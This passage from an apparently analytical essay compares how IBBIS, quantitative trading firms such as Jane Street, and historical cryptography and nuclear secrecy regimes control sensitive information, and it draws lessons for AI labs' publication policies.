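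Other researchers needed the designs to check these results, but a criminal could use them to look for sequences that still escaped detection. The team therefore gave the sensitive files to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation in Geneva. The system works as follows:

1. The files are in tiers according to how dangerous they are, from summaries to detailed data and working software.
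2. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their employer and what they want to do with the material.
3. IBBIS checks these details, and biosecurity experts consider whether the purpose is legitimate.
4. A successful applicant signs an agreement that limits how they may use the material and forbids them to pass it on.
5. IBBIS releases the material in the tier it has approved.

IBBIS can relax the restrictions when the danger has passed, and another organisation will take over the files if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave it an endowment to pay for storage and reviews, so access doesn't depend on continued fundraising. Conjecture's infohazard policy has no equivalent arrangements for reviewing old secrets or for handling them if the company closes.

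There don't appear to be any published figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long decisions take, so this promising design has no public record of success. It relies on contracts, which offer little protection against an applicant who has lied about their purpose and lives where IBBIS can't sue.

It also has an easier job than the flu board had, because thousands of protein sequences are too many to memorise, and the people who most need them are the relatively few who build and test screening software. The flu papers' most sensitive content included a handful of mutations that an expert could easily remember. The protein files are closer in size to a lab's training pipeline, and the mutations to the attention formula.

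### Secrecy in trading firms

Quantitative trading firms look for patterns in prices and write software to trade on them. A competitor who learns a pattern will trade on it too, which moves prices and leaves less profit for the firm that found it. An AI lab loses part of its lead when a method leaks, but its model still works as well as before.

Managers at quantitative trading firms decide who may know a strategy, and employment contracts discourage staff from taking it to a competitor. Many firms pay part of successful traders' large bonuses years later, so anyone who resigns may lose millions. Many also require departing staff to wait before joining a competitor, often six months to two years. By then, changes in the market may have made their knowledge much less useful.

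Paying traders to stay at home can save a firm more than it costs by delaying competition. Suppose a strategy earns $1 billion a year and a competitor's arrival would halve that. Each month of delay is then worth about $42 million, so a firm that pays two traders $10 million each to stay at home for a year recovers the cost in about two weeks.

In early 2024 two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left Jane Street, a New York trading firm, for the hedge fund Millennium Management. They had signed confidentiality agreements but reportedly no non-competes, which would have made them wait before joining a competitor. In April Jane Street sued them and Millennium, alleging that they were using a very valuable strategy the traders had learned at Jane Street. The strategy was largely in the two men's heads, so the firm couldn't rely on a trail of copied files like the one Linwei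 Ding left at Google.

Jane Street pointed instead to its profits from the strategy, which it said had fallen by about half after Millennium began trading in the same market. An AI lab would rarely have this kind of evidence, because its revenue doesn't drop overnight when a competitor adopts its training method. But profits can fall for other reasons, including competition from firms that found the pattern independently. The traders and Millennium denied taking any secret, and argued that the men were using their general skill and experience.

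The public version of the lawsuit concealed what the strategy was and where Jane Street used it. At a public hearing that April, lawyers revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made about $1 billion in 2023. Options are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Other trading firms then knew that the opportunity existed, how much it was worth and which market to search.

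The Indian securities regulator traced its inquiry into Jane Street to news reports about the lawsuit. In July 2025 it temporarily barred the firm from trading in India and ordered it to hand over about 570 million dollars, accusing it of manipulating a share index. Jane Street denied the accusation. It had settled the lawsuit with Millennium in December 2024 on undisclosed terms, so the court never decided whether the strategy was a trade secret or whether anyone had misused it.

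An AI lab that sued over a one-line insight would take a similar risk, because it would have to describe the insight to the judge and the other side's lawyers. A court can seal documents and close a hearing, but a few careless words from a lawyer could still reveal which part of a model the insight concerns.

### What AI labs could borrow

The table compares these arrangements with those in AI labs, nuclear research and secret patents.

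| Field | Asset | Who decides | Sanction | Access for outsiders | Route to release | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Training methods and other insights | The lab | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution for theft | Chosen evaluators, under contract | The lab chooses to publish | Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google |
| Nuclear secrecy | Weapon designs and data on nuclear materials | Government officials | Prison, up to life | People with clearances who need the data | Officials declassify it | Fuchs gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union |
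| Secret patents | Inventions in patent applications | The Patent Office, usually at the military's request | Prison or a fine | Only with official permission | The office lifts the order or lets it lapse | A 1987 order covered work already presented abroad |
| Cryptography | Research papers | The author, after advice from the NSA | None within the scheme | None arranged | The author can publish at any time | A colleague leaked Merkle's paper |
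| Biology, H5N1 | Methods and mutations | Authors and journals, after advice from the board | None for ignoring the board | Proposed but never set up | The board reverses its advice | Nobody could share the methods selectively |
| Biology, IBBIS | Protein designs and software | IBBIS and its experts | Legal action for breach of contract | Vetted applicants, by tier | IBBIS relaxes the restrictions | None publicly known |
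| Quantitative finance | Trading strategies | The firm | Lost bonuses and lawsuits | Normally none | None planned | Lawyers named Jane Street's market in court |

A lab could most easily copy the procedural protections that American officials offered cryptographers. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, began asking some grant holders to let it check sensitive results before publication, but they could publish if the check took longer than 60 days. A lab could likewise set a deadline for its reviewers, give researchers a written reason for any refusal, and let them appeal to people who hadn't taken part in the first decision. DeepMind's researchers have complained about having to persuade several colleagues in order to publish, and a deadline would at least stop a busy reviewer from blocking a paper by doing nothing.

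Labs could also keep the list of forbidden subjects short. Pierce notes that a voluntary system of press censorship in the First World War was largely ineffective because publications that hadn't joined printed the information. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code that named particular types of military information. A short list shared by several labs might address Kosoy's complaint that each lab makes its own rules. However, any lab that refused to join could still publish what the others withheld.

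A common reviewer for all labs would be harder to arrange than in cryptography. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA understood their papers better than almost anyone. AI has many thousands of researchers, and those best able to recognise a valuable training method mostly work for companies that would like to use it. A government body such as CAISI could review papers without competing with their authors, but it would need enough experts, and its files would attract spies.

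The IBBIS model would suit code, large datasets and detailed test results, especially if outside researchers need them to check a lab's safety claims. An independent organization could hold the material and decide who gets access, so the lab couldn't shut out its critics. The model would do little for a one-line insight, which can't be divided into tiers.

Labs already use large salaries and shares to keep researchers, as trading firms use bonuses. In Britain, labs can pay departing researchers to wait before joining a competitor, but in California they generally can't require anyone to accept such an arrangement. Trading firms also have less need to tell outsiders anything. They can profit from a strategy for years without selling it to customers, whereas a lab has to release models that competitors can study. A lab that disclosed as little as a trading firm would find it harder to attract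 researchers who want to publish, and its evaluators would have much less to examine.
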